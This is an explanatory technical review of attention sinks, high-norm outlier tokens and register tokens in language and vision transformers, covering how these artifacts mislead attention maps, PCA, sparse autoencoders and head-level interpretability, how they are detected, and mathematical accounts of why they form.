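# How attention sinks, high-norm tokens and register tokens distort the concepts read from transformers

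## Reading concepts from attention and activations

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small squares in an image. Today's language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer, partly through attention, a mechanism by which each token's vector takes in information from the others. Nobody decides in advance what the vectors will mean, so researchers try to work it out afterwards. Concept extraction is the search for human-understandable features, such as "dog", "edge of an object" or "name of an aunt", in a model's attention or in these internal vectors, which are called activations.

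Attention sinks are the few tokens that draw a large share of the attention from many other tokens, whatever those tokens contain. High-norm tokens are the few whose vectors have a far larger norm, or length, than the rest. The same token is often both, and it often holds little information about the input. A method that treats attention or length as a sign of content can therefore report a concept where there is none. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies of sinks alone.

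### Patches and special tokens

Most vision transformers (ViTs) still turn images into tokens using the method from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The model cuts the image into a grid of square patches, flattens the pixels of each patch into a list, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed size (768 numbers in the paper's Base model). It then adds a position embedding to each vector, which is a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches 16 pixels on a side, becomes 196 tokens.

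Most models also add special tokens, which have a fixed role and stand for no part of the input. BOS marks the start of a text, SEP separates one passage from the next, and CLS collects a summary of the whole input. BERT, an older language model that many attention studies use, reads two paragraphs in the order CLS, first paragraph, SEP, second paragraph, SEP. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted CLS for images by putting a learned vector in front of the patches. The classifier reads only that vector's final state.

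### One attention head

Each layer holds several attention heads that run side by side, 12 in every layer of the Base model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head as a device for moving information from one token to another. Write x_j for the vector of token j. The head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j:

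$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The dimension of the key vectors is d, and the exponential-and-divide step is the softmax. The attention weight A_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The weights for one query are positive and sum to one. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 give weights of about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 give exactly the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. The softmax therefore has no output that means "nothing here matches", and it must always distribute all the weight among the tokens.

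The weights mix the values, and a fourth matrix turns the mixture into the head's output:

$$h_i = W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The model adds h_i and the outputs of the other heads to x_i. The sum is the token's residual stream, which is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Other layers, called MLPs, sit between the attention layers and work on one token at a time, so information passes between tokens only through attention heads.

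Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head attends is separable from what it moves. W_Q and W_K determine the attention weights, while W_V and W_O determine what the head moves from each token it attends to. A plot of the attention weights therefore leaves out what the head moves.

### Reading an attention map

The most direct way to read concepts from attention is to plot one query's weights over the text or image as an attention map. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known example in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. They trained ViTs without labels, using a method they named DINO, and plotted the last-layer attention from CLS. The maps outlined objects. To measure how closely, they kept the patches that held 60 percent of the attention and compared the region these covered with the object's true region by Jaccard similarity (the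 area the two share, divided by the area that either covers). The DINO model scored 45.9 out of 100, compared with 27.3 for a ViT of the same size trained with labels and 22.0 for a random baseline.

The outlines were real but rough. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports that these maps are still too noisy to locate objects directly, because training tunes the CLS token for matching whole images.

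*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses attention to define concepts. Its classifier, BotCL, adds an attention step to an older kind of vision network. Each of a preset number of concept slots compares its own learned vector with every region of the image. BotCL then sums each slot's attention over the image and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of that concept. The last stage classifies the image using only these scores. On a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, different slots attended to the head, the wing, the back and the feet. But because the score depends on total attention, attention on the background would raise it just as much as attention on a wing.

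Reading concepts from attention maps assumes that high attention marks relevance. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) described this assumption in language models, where a larger attention weight is taken to mean a larger contribution to the output. They objected that it ignores the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. Attention maps are still a common explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes last-layer CLS attention as one of the usual explanation methods for ViTs, but warns that raw attention gives a partial view of information flow and may not match a feature's importance.

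For a photograph of a kite in a clear sky, the attention map from CLS should have one bright spot, at the kite. In many large ViTs, it would also have several bright spots in the sky, each a single patch of plain blue and some brighter than the kite, while neighboring patches of the same blue stay dark. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such patches mainly in uniform background, where a patch closely resembles its neighbors. They are artifacts, meaning peaks in a map that do not reflect the content at that position. A reader who takes brightness for relevance will wrongly conclude that the model relies on those patches of sky, or even that it has a concept located there. Whatever produces the artifacts is a confound, a factor that creates the signal a method reads as a concept although the concept did not cause it.

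*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports the same problem in a robot. To understand the robot's failures, the team plotted the attention of the tokens that encode its actions over the images from its three cameras, but the maps were unreadable. They traced the problem to the position embeddings of a ready-made image encoder, where one grid cell had a norm of 313 against a mean of 22. A position embedding is the same for every image, so an attention peak that comes from it does not depend on what the camera sees in that cell. The team then trained a model with register tokens and other added slots for attention, and on a popcorn-making task its attention followed the bag the robot was reaching for. Because they made several changes together, the result does not show which one fixed the maps.

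A register token is an extra token, not part of the input, where the model can store information it would otherwise put in artifact tokens. In Darcet and colleagues' design, the register's starting value is learned during training, as it is for the CLS token, and the model discards the register's output at the end.

### Decomposing activations

Researchers can also decompose the token vectors directly, without using attention. The simplest tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. *DINOv2* (2023), a successor to DINO, ran PCA on patch vectors and kept the patches with a positive value on the first component, which was enough to separate the main object from the background. It then ran a second PCA on the remaining patches of three images from the same category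 and colored each patch by its top three components. Corresponding parts of the objects had matching colors even when pose and style differed.

Such pictures are still a standard way to show what a vision model encodes. The signs of the components and their assignment to colors are arbitrary, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports trying all 48 combinations (eight choices of sign times six color assignments) and printing the most visually compelling one. This choice changes the colors but not the shapes, though it shows how much people judge these images by eye.

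PCA can give at most as many components as the vector has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lifts that limit. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, where each direction is meant to be one feature. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one on a DINOv2 model with four registers. Each token vector of 768 numbers became a weighted sum of eight directions out of 32,000:

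$$x \approx \sum_{c} z_c\, d_c$$

Here d_c is a direction and z_c is its strength, which is zero for nearly every c. Training minimized the squared difference between the two sides over all tokens, and the sums recovered more than 88 percent of the variance. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model stores far more features than it has dimensions, each as its own direction nearly perpendicular to the others, with only a few active at once. Fel and colleagues found this hypothesis only partly right for their model, because its vectors were denser and more clustered than the hypothesis predicts.

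They also found concepts that belong to the register tokens and track properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. Other concepts, which they named "Elsewhere" concepts, fire everywhere in an image except on the object, and classification depends on them. Background activity can therefore be content, so its location alone is not enough to classify it as an artifact.

This route rests on the assumption that large variance marks important features. PCA ranks directions by variance, and an SAE's squared-error loss has a similar effect. For the same proportional error, a vector ten times as long adds a hundred times as much to the loss, unless the researcher rescales the vectors first. In DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues measured outlier patches with norms about ten times those of ordinary patches.

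### Decomposing attention itself

PCA and SAEs analyze activations as a set of vectors, without using the structure of the model that produced them. A structure-aware decomposition instead splits the computation into the model's own components, most obviously its attention heads. Researchers look at which tokens a head connects across many texts and name the head after that pattern, assuming that the pattern shows what the head does.

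Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) cast some doubt on that assumption in *HeadVis*. They built a tool for browsing attention heads and used it on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head that earlier work had described as measuring line width does at least two other things: it links the halves of a split year (776 back to 1, in 1776) and the pieces of a split word. Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a real laugh. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambia-related information onto that "a", so the token carried content from elsewhere in the text even though the attention pattern looked like noise or a sink. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

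A finer decomposition explains a single attention score. Before the softmax, and leaving out the scaling, the score is x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. If an SAE has already written both token vectors as sums of features, the product multiplies out into one term for each pair of features:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_{a,b} z_a^{(i)} z_b^{(j)}\left(d_a^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_b\right)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applied this to a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Knowing that the last token attends to "Sally" doesn't explain why it does. The largest terms pointed to two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of the relevant heads, the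 model offered generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This intervention makes the result much stronger evidence than an attention map would be.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the same scores into interpretable subspaces and reports how much of each score remains unexplained. Explaining the scores does not fully explain the attention weights, because the softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain this competition between positions, which determines how much attention a sink receives.

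### Attention, norm and contribution

Arguments about artifacts often run three quantities together.

| Quantity | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Attention received | A_ij, for one query or averaged over many | attention map |
| Norm | the length of x_j | norm map (lengths laid out over the image grid) |
| Contribution | A_ij W_O v_j, what token j adds to the head's output for token i | seldom plotted |

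A token's attention weight does not determine how much it contributes to the output. A token can take most of the attention and add almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero; Kobayashi and colleagues found roughly this for SEP in BERT. A token with a small weight can also dominate the output if its transformed value is large. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that both attracts attention and carries little information. Defining sinks by attention alone is looser, but has the advantage that their contribution can be measured instead of assumed.

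Most transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before computing attention, so a high norm (the vector's length) cannot by itself raise a token's attention score; the vector's direction has to fit the query. Darcet and colleagues also measured norms at the model's output, after the last attention head, while a last-layer attention map depends on the vectors that enter that layer. High norm and high attention do often coincide, but that is an empirical finding, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reassesses the claimed link between artifacts and high-norm tokens.

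Even contribution covers only the head's output, which later layers may ignore or another head may cancel. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) separates plausible explanations, which look sensible to an expert, from faithful ones, which identify what the model uses, and argues that only intervention can show an explanation is faithful. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports such a test on models that take both images and text. Removing an image sink changed the attention map, but models with full attention gave nearly the same answers. The freed attention went to a sink in the text, not to the object in question.

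## Where attention and large norms collect in trained models

### From SEP to the first token

Researchers observed attention sinks in BERT years before anyone named them. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) averaged the attention that each head gives to each type of token. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, heads attended mostly to CLS in the early layers, to SEP in the middle layers, and to periods and commas in the deep layers. These few tokens often received more than half of a head's attention.

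Xiao and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They studied language models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, heads in the first two layers attended mainly to recent tokens, while heads in the deeper layers attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the token vectors in a middle layer of the same Llama model. The median coordinate had a magnitude of 0.2, and the largest reached 2,622. A short sentence gave about 40,000 coordinates, of which at most four were extreme, always in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The team named these extreme values massive activations.

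In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appeared on the first token and on the first period or line break. In Llama 2 13B they appeared only on the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". They first appeared in the output of layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model. From layer 3 on, most of the attention in the 7B model went to the tokens with massive activations. Later models have reached even larger values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format.

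Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022 as coordinates that are large for many tokens at once. Massive activations occur on only a handful of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in the smaller Llama model and 25 in the larger, and none of them coincided with a coordinate that held massive activations.

### How general sinks are

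Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the observation into a count. For each head they computed the average attention that token k receives from all the tokens able to see it, in a text of T tokens:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}A_{ik}$$

A head has a sink on the first token if α_1 exceeds 0.3. By this rule, 99 percent of heads in Llama 3 8B had one, 97 percent in Mistral-7B, 92 percent in Llama 2 7B and 77 percent in GPT2-XL. When the input was tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the shares fell to 91, 75, 90 and 70 percent, in the same order, so the content of the text evidently has little effect on whether a head has a sink.

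When the text was a single repeated token, the share dropped to zero in the Llama and Mistral models but stayed at 62 percent in GPT2-XL. In Llama and Mistral, a token's position affects only the comparison of queries with keys. Gu and colleagues proved that identical tokens at the start of a text therefore have identical vectors in every layer. Every copy has the massive activations, so attention spreads over all the copies. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, so the copies have different vectors.

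Sinks appear even in very small models and largely persist after later training. The same team found them in Pythia-14M, a research model with 14 million parameters. Further training as a chat assistant left the share almost unchanged in Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 97 to 88 percent in Mistral-7B.

The first token is special because of its position in the text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested each token in a model's vocabulary in first position for massive activations. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary had them there, and the same tokens rarely had them in other positions. The few tokens without them in first position were mostly rare characters that hardly appeared in the training data.

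They also traced the massive activations through the layers of Llama 2 7B. The MLP of the second layer adds the extreme values to the residual stream, the following layers barely change them, and the MLP of the 31st of 32 layers cancels them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. Anyone who measures norms only at the output of such a model can therefore miss the massive activations entirely. These results confirm the 2024 findings and make them more precise.

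Newer designs change this profile. Many recent language models use full attention, which compares every pair of tokens, in only some layers. The rest use linear attention, which needs less compute because it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tracked the most attended token through the layers of these hybrids. When one layer in twelve used full attention, the token's largest coordinate peaked just before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4 percent of cases. With more full-attention layers, the peaks merged into the familiar plateau. The pattern recurred in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters.

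Diffusion language models start from masked tokens and fill them in step by step. Their sinks tend to move during this process, according to the review of earlier work in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026). In models that process both images and text, the survey by Su and colleagues describes sinks on the first text token and on background image patches.

### When sinks appear in training

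A newly initialized language model has no sinks. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps, and sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them. Sinks disappeared when the models were trained for the same number of steps on much less text.

The team also moved the sink by changing the training texts. When they replaced the first two tokens of every text with random ones, the sink shifted to the second token, where 14 percent of heads had a sink, compared with 2 percent on the first. When they put one fixed token in second or third place throughout training, the sink settled on that token. The architecture therefore does not force the sink into the first position, although ordinary training puts it there.

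In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined ten checkpoints (copies saved during training) from each of three open models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. Xu counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token at least 30 times the attention that token would get if attention were spread evenly. The table shows the share of sink heads, with training measured in billions of tokens.

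| Model | Early | Middle | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10.9% at 6 | 46.1% at 80 | 57.8% at 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 7.4% at 117 | 70.3% at 264 | 80.9% at 3,048 |
| OLMoE | 3.5% at 20 | 42.2% at 104 | 75.8% at 5,117 |

The rise was gradual in Pythia and OLMoE but abrupt in OLMo 1B, although OLMo and OLMoE were trained on the same text. None of the 30 checkpoints had a sink head in the first two layers, which agrees with what Xiao and colleagues saw in Llama 2. Xu concludes that sinks start in the middle of the network and spread outward. This describes Pythia and OLMoE well, but in OLMo the first sinks appeared in the fourth to sixth of 16 layers, closer to the bottom than to the middle.

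Xu also compared sinks with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", such a head attends to B and helps the model predict it again. OLMo had three induction heads after 23 billion tokens, but half of all its heads were sink heads only after 264 billion. Xu reports gaps of 10 to 20 times for OLMo and OLMoE, but these gaps compare very different milestones, three heads and half of all heads. If the sink milestone is lowered to a tenth of all heads, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of two (20 and 41 billion tokens), and Pythia reaches both milestones at the same checkpoint. The evidence that induction heads and sinks form at separate times is therefore convincing for OLMo but weak for OLMoE and Pythia.

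In every model studied, a head that became a sink head stayed one. Heads gained and lost the induction role during training, and some induction heads turned into sink heads. A label given to a head early in training may therefore no longer fit the finished model.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked attention and the size of token vectors during the training of a model built like Pythia-410M. In the middle and later layers, the first token's share of attention rose sharply, and its vector became much larger than the others. Sinks and large activations do not always grow together. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46 to 63 percent, while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

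### Outlier patches in vision transformers

In a ViT, every patch can attend to every other patch, so no patch has the special position of a first token. Sinks and high norms appear on different patches in different images.

Darcet and colleagues made most of their measurements on DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model. Over a small set of images, the norms of its output patch vectors fell into two groups. Most were between 0 and 100, and 2.37 percent were above 150, which would be about six patches in a 16-by-16 grid. The high-norm vectors began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes (Large, Huge and giant).

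The team compared each patch with its four neighbors just after the patch embedding, before any attention, and found that outliers resemble their neighbors. This similarity cannot fully explain which patches become outliers, because only a few of the many near-identical patches in a clear sky do.

Sun, Chen and colleagues checked three ViT-Large models for massive activations. CLIP (trained on images with captions) and DINOv2 had fewer than four per image, always in the same coordinates but on varying patches. In CLIP they first appeared at layer 13, much later than in Llama 2 7B, where they appear at layer 2. MAE, which was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, had none. One of its coordinates was large for every token, which lengthens all the vectors without distinguishing any patch.

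In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated Darcet's measurements on more models. They confirmed the results for DINOv2-g, including the link between outliers and plain regions. Beyond the DINOv2 family, model size was a poor predictor of outliers. DeiT3-S, a small model trained on labeled images, had them. OpenCLIP-B, an open version of CLIP, had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. DINOv2-S, DINOv2-B and the original DINO had none.

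Darcet and colleagues had already noted outliers in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at size Base, and wrote that they could not fully determine which aspects of training cause them. Their finding that outliers appear only at size Large and above applies to DINOv2, not to ViTs in general.

The patterns differed again in Swin and PVT, two hierarchical ViTs, which reduce the resolution of the grid from stage to stage. Swin also limits attention to small windows, and PVT shrinks the set of keys and values. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in versions of both with fewer than 90 million parameters. In Swin, these tokens formed clusters on coherent parts of the image and were set apart only by a slight similarity to their neighbors. In PVT, they gathered in a few local regions, and in the version the team examined more closely, neither high-norm nor ordinary tokens resembled their neighbors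 at all. In these models, a high norm is a poor sign that a patch shows plain background.

### High attention without high norm

Darcet's team used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. This causes no problem for DINOv2-g, because high attention and large norms occur in nearly the same places. Baxevanakis and colleagues mapped the last-layer attention from CLS and the output norms for each image, and in DINOv2-g the two maps were nearly identical.

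DINOv2-L's attention maps had a dominant peak on a patch with an unremarkable norm, and its norm maps looked much cleaner. The team therefore distinguishes high-attention tokens from high-norm tokens. They show this difference in maps of four images, which is enough to establish that it occurs but provides little evidence of how often.

The result is hard to reconcile with two earlier ones. Darcet's team had listed Large among the DINOv2 sizes with outliers, and Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations in DINOv2-L. Where each team measured may explain part of the discrepancy. Sun's team showed results for the next-to-last layer, while Baxevanakis's team measured the output of the last one. If the end of DINOv2-L cancels extreme values, as the end of Llama 2 7B does, a patch could have a high norm when the last layer computes its attention and an ordinary norm afterwards. Darcet's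 team also measured at the output, so the discrepancy with their result may instead come from a difference between the models. They retrained some DINOv2 models on another set of images, while Baxevanakis's team used the public ones. DINOv2-L remains a doubtful example of high attention without high norm until someone measures the same copy of it layer by layer.

Language models offer cleaner evidence that a token can attract attention without a massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they rescale vectors between layers. In the standard model, 46 percent of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. With one alternative rescaling method, the largest activation fell to 92, but 42 percent of heads still had a sink. With another, the largest activation was 153 and 61 percent of heads had a sink.

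### What each detection rule counts

Studies that seem to disagree about sinks or outliers have often counted different things. The simplest rule counts a token as an outlier if its norm exceeds a cutoff. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 for DINOv2-g by eye, because it falls between the model's two groups of norms, and they warn that the right value varies between models.

Baxevanakis and colleagues needed a rule that works for any model, so for their comparisons of token types they marked the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms. A percentile adapts to each model's scale, but it fixes the number of outliers in advance. It marks 2,000 of 100,000 patch vectors, whether these are ten times as long as the others or barely longer. DINOv2-S has no outliers in its norm maps, yet the rule still labels 2 percent of its tokens as outliers. The mislabeling shows in the team's own comparison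 with neighboring patches, where the marked patches in DINOv2-S resembled their neighbors less than ordinary patches did, the reverse of the pattern in DINOv2-g. Any later comparison of "outlier" and "normal" tokens in such a model is between slightly longer ordinary tokens and slightly shorter ones. The rule can also mark too few tokens. If 2.37 percent are true outliers, as Darcet's team measured, it misses about one in six of them.

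The rule of Sun, Chen and colleagues applies to single coordinates and counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. Unlike a percentile cutoff, this rule can flag no activations at all, as happened with MAE. But the floor of 100 suits models with a certain scale of activations. In one of the retrained 7-billion-parameter models, the largest value was 92, just below the floor.

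Attention rules have similar weaknesses. The survey by Su and colleagues describes one that adds up all the attention a token receives and compares the total with the average total μ over the L tokens of the input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}A_{ij}>\tau\,\mu$$

The survey gives 1,000 as an example of the threshold τ. Each of the L queries distributes exactly one unit of attention, so the average total μ is always 1 and no token can receive more than L. With τ at 1,000, no token can count as a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, or in an image of 196 patches.

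In left-to-right models, summing the attention a token receives also favors early tokens, because more queries can see them. Gu and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the number of queries. Their cutoff of 0.3 is moderate, since even attention would give the first token of a 64-token text an average of about 0.07. They acknowledge that no principle determines the cutoff. Because the share of heads that pass it falls as texts get longer, they compare models at a fixed length. Xu used 256-token texts, where 30 times an even share is roughly a tenth of a query's attention. Xu's percentages therefore can't be compared directly with Gu's.

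Su, Sun and colleagues combined the two kinds of rule. In hybrid models, the token with the largest activation often changed from layer to layer, so ranking by size mixed up the histories of different tokens. They instead picked the token that received the most attention, averaged over all heads and full-attention layers, and then followed its largest coordinate through the network. Because attention alone determines the choice of token, its activations may or may not be large.

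The table brings together where sinks or high-norm tokens sit in each type of model and how researchers found them.

| Model type | Where they sit | How researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | CLS, then SEP, then periods and commas as layers get deeper | average attention per token type (Clark and colleagues) |
| Left-to-right language models | first token; in some models also punctuation and words like "and" | average attention above 0.3 (Gu and colleagues); extreme coordinates (Sun, Chen and colleagues) |
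| Hybrid language models | usually the first token, with peaks just before full-attention layers | most attended token, then its largest coordinate (Su, Sun and colleagues) |
| Large plain ViTs such as DINOv2-g | a few patches in uniform areas | output norm above 150 (Darcet and colleagues) |
| Swin and PVT | clusters on coherent parts (Swin) or in local regions (PVT) | norm maps (Baxevanakis and colleagues) |

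None of these rules shows what the tokens do for the model. Darcet and colleagues interpreted the outlier patches as storage for information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the massive activations in ViTs hardly change from one image to the next, and interpreted them as constants that the model adds to its computation. Both interpretations fit patches that are few, have high norms and come from plain areas of the image. A patch's similarity to its neighbors does not decide between them, because it describes the input pixels, and 40 layers later the vector may hold something else entirely. To choose between them, researchers have to decode what the vectors contain, or alter the vectors and see how the output changes.

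## Mathematical accounts of why attention sinks form

Softmax weights sum to one, so an attention head must distribute all its attention even when no token matches the query. Most theories of sinks start from this constraint and try to explain what a model gains by sending the surplus to one token. The explanation affects how to interpret attention to a sink in an attention map. This attention may be a null signal, which shows only that the head did nothing for this query. It may reflect a threshold that other tokens must exceed before the head responds to them. Or the sink may hold a message, which is information about the input that the head collects there. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the null reading with the message reading, in which the sink stores information the model needs later.

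### A head that finds no match

Take a query that can see 1,000 tokens and has a score of 0 with each of them. Every token gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 value vectors to the residual stream, although none of the tokens matched. Now add a sink with score s. To take 90 percent of the attention, it needs

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+1000}=0.9\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\ln 9000\approx 9.1$$

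If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a tenth of that average, so the head does almost nothing. The required score grows slowly with the length of the text, reaching 11.4 with 10,000 other tokens.

The same sink also reduces the attention to tokens that do match, and its score works as a threshold. If one of the 1,000 tokens has a score of 6, it gets 29 percent of the attention without the sink but only 4 percent with it. At a score of 12, it gets 94 percent even with the sink.

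Some trained heads behave this way. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) studied an artificial version of this task. Each character was drawn with fixed probabilities that depended on the character before it, except after any of three trigger characters, when the model had to copy the character before the trigger.

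### The sink's key as a bias

A score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token has an unusually short key, which by itself would lower its score. It wins because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. The first token can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its key. Gu and colleagues compare it to a key bias, a learned constant k* that competes with the real keys:

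$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\exp(q_i\cdot k^{*}/\sqrt d)+\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

If the value paired with k* is zero, k* only lowers the other weights. Su and colleagues report in their survey that when Gu and colleagues added a learnable key bias to their models, the sink moved from the first token to the bias. Gu's team also trained models with sigmoid attention, which weighs each token separately and does not make the weights sum to one. These models, with up to one billion parameters, had no sinks.

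On this account, attention to the sink reflects a threshold, q·k*, that varies with the query. A heavy weight on the sink means that the other scores fell well below this threshold.

Su and colleagues also cite a measurement showing that, for each head, the sinks' contribution to the output points in almost the same direction for every query. They take this as strong evidence that sinks act as a constant bias. However, this result is guaranteed for a head with a single sink, because the contribution is one fixed value vector times a positive weight, so the measurement is informative only for heads with several sinks. It also ignores the contribution's length, so it does not show that the contribution is equally strong for every query, or that it is close to zero.

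### Protection against over-mixing

Attention averages vectors, and many layers of averaging can make all tokens alike. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and propose that sinks slow it down. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i at the input alters token j after L layers, and prove an upper bound:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

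A path is a route from i to j with one step per layer. The factor ᾱ adds up the heads' attention weights for a step, plus a term for staying in place, and C limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Information from later tokens cannot pass through the first token, which attends only to itself, so attention to the sink leaves less weight for all these paths. If sinks take 90 percent of the attention in every layer and the other weights shrink in proportion, a path with two hops between tokens loses 99 percent of its weight.

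The derivation of the bound treats the attention weights as fixed when the input changes and leaves out normalization. The bound is also only an upper limit, so lowering it reduces the maximum possible mixing, but the actual amount may not fall.

Barbero and colleagues expected larger models and longer training texts to produce more sinks. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80 percent of their attention rose from 46 percent in the 8B model to 78 percent in the 405B model. In models of about 120 million parameters that they trained themselves, sinks were nearly absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer texts. In Gemma 7B, changing one word ("greatest" to "best") disturbed the other tokens' vectors far more without BOS. This test is less convincing because it may partly show how a model behaves when it no longer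 works properly. When they removed BOS from one of their own models, trained with BOS always in first place, its loss (prediction error) jumped from 2.69 to 7.56.

By contrast, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that raising the maximum length of the training texts from 256 to 4,096 tokens in 7-billion-parameter models left the share of sink heads between 42 and 46 percent. When they trained only on predictions beyond the first 1,024 tokens, the share fell to 13 percent, although over-mixing should be worst in long texts. They conclude that sinks mainly help a head attend to nearby tokens rather than distant ones.

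Over-mixing also doesn't explain why models use sinks in particular, because a token that attends only to itself avoids mixing too, as Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They proved that a head's value and output matrices can cancel the effect of even attention, but in most heads of the four language models they measured, more even attention made tokens more alike. They also proved that, in a wide range of settings, a sink needs smaller weights than having each token attend only to itself. Training usually penalizes large weights, which favors the sink. This fits an earlier experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 15 to 41 percent, though the 15 percent without any penalty must have another cause.

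If sinks prevent mixing, attention to them is a null signal, but its size still matters. When a sink takes 90 percent of the attention, deleting it and rescaling the other weights to sum to one makes those weights ten times larger, and the map would show mixing that the sink had prevented.

### When a sink is necessary

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax transformer cannot solve one kind of task without a sink. Each input starts with BOS, and exactly one later token carries a trigger mark. Every token except BOS also contains random numbers. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero.

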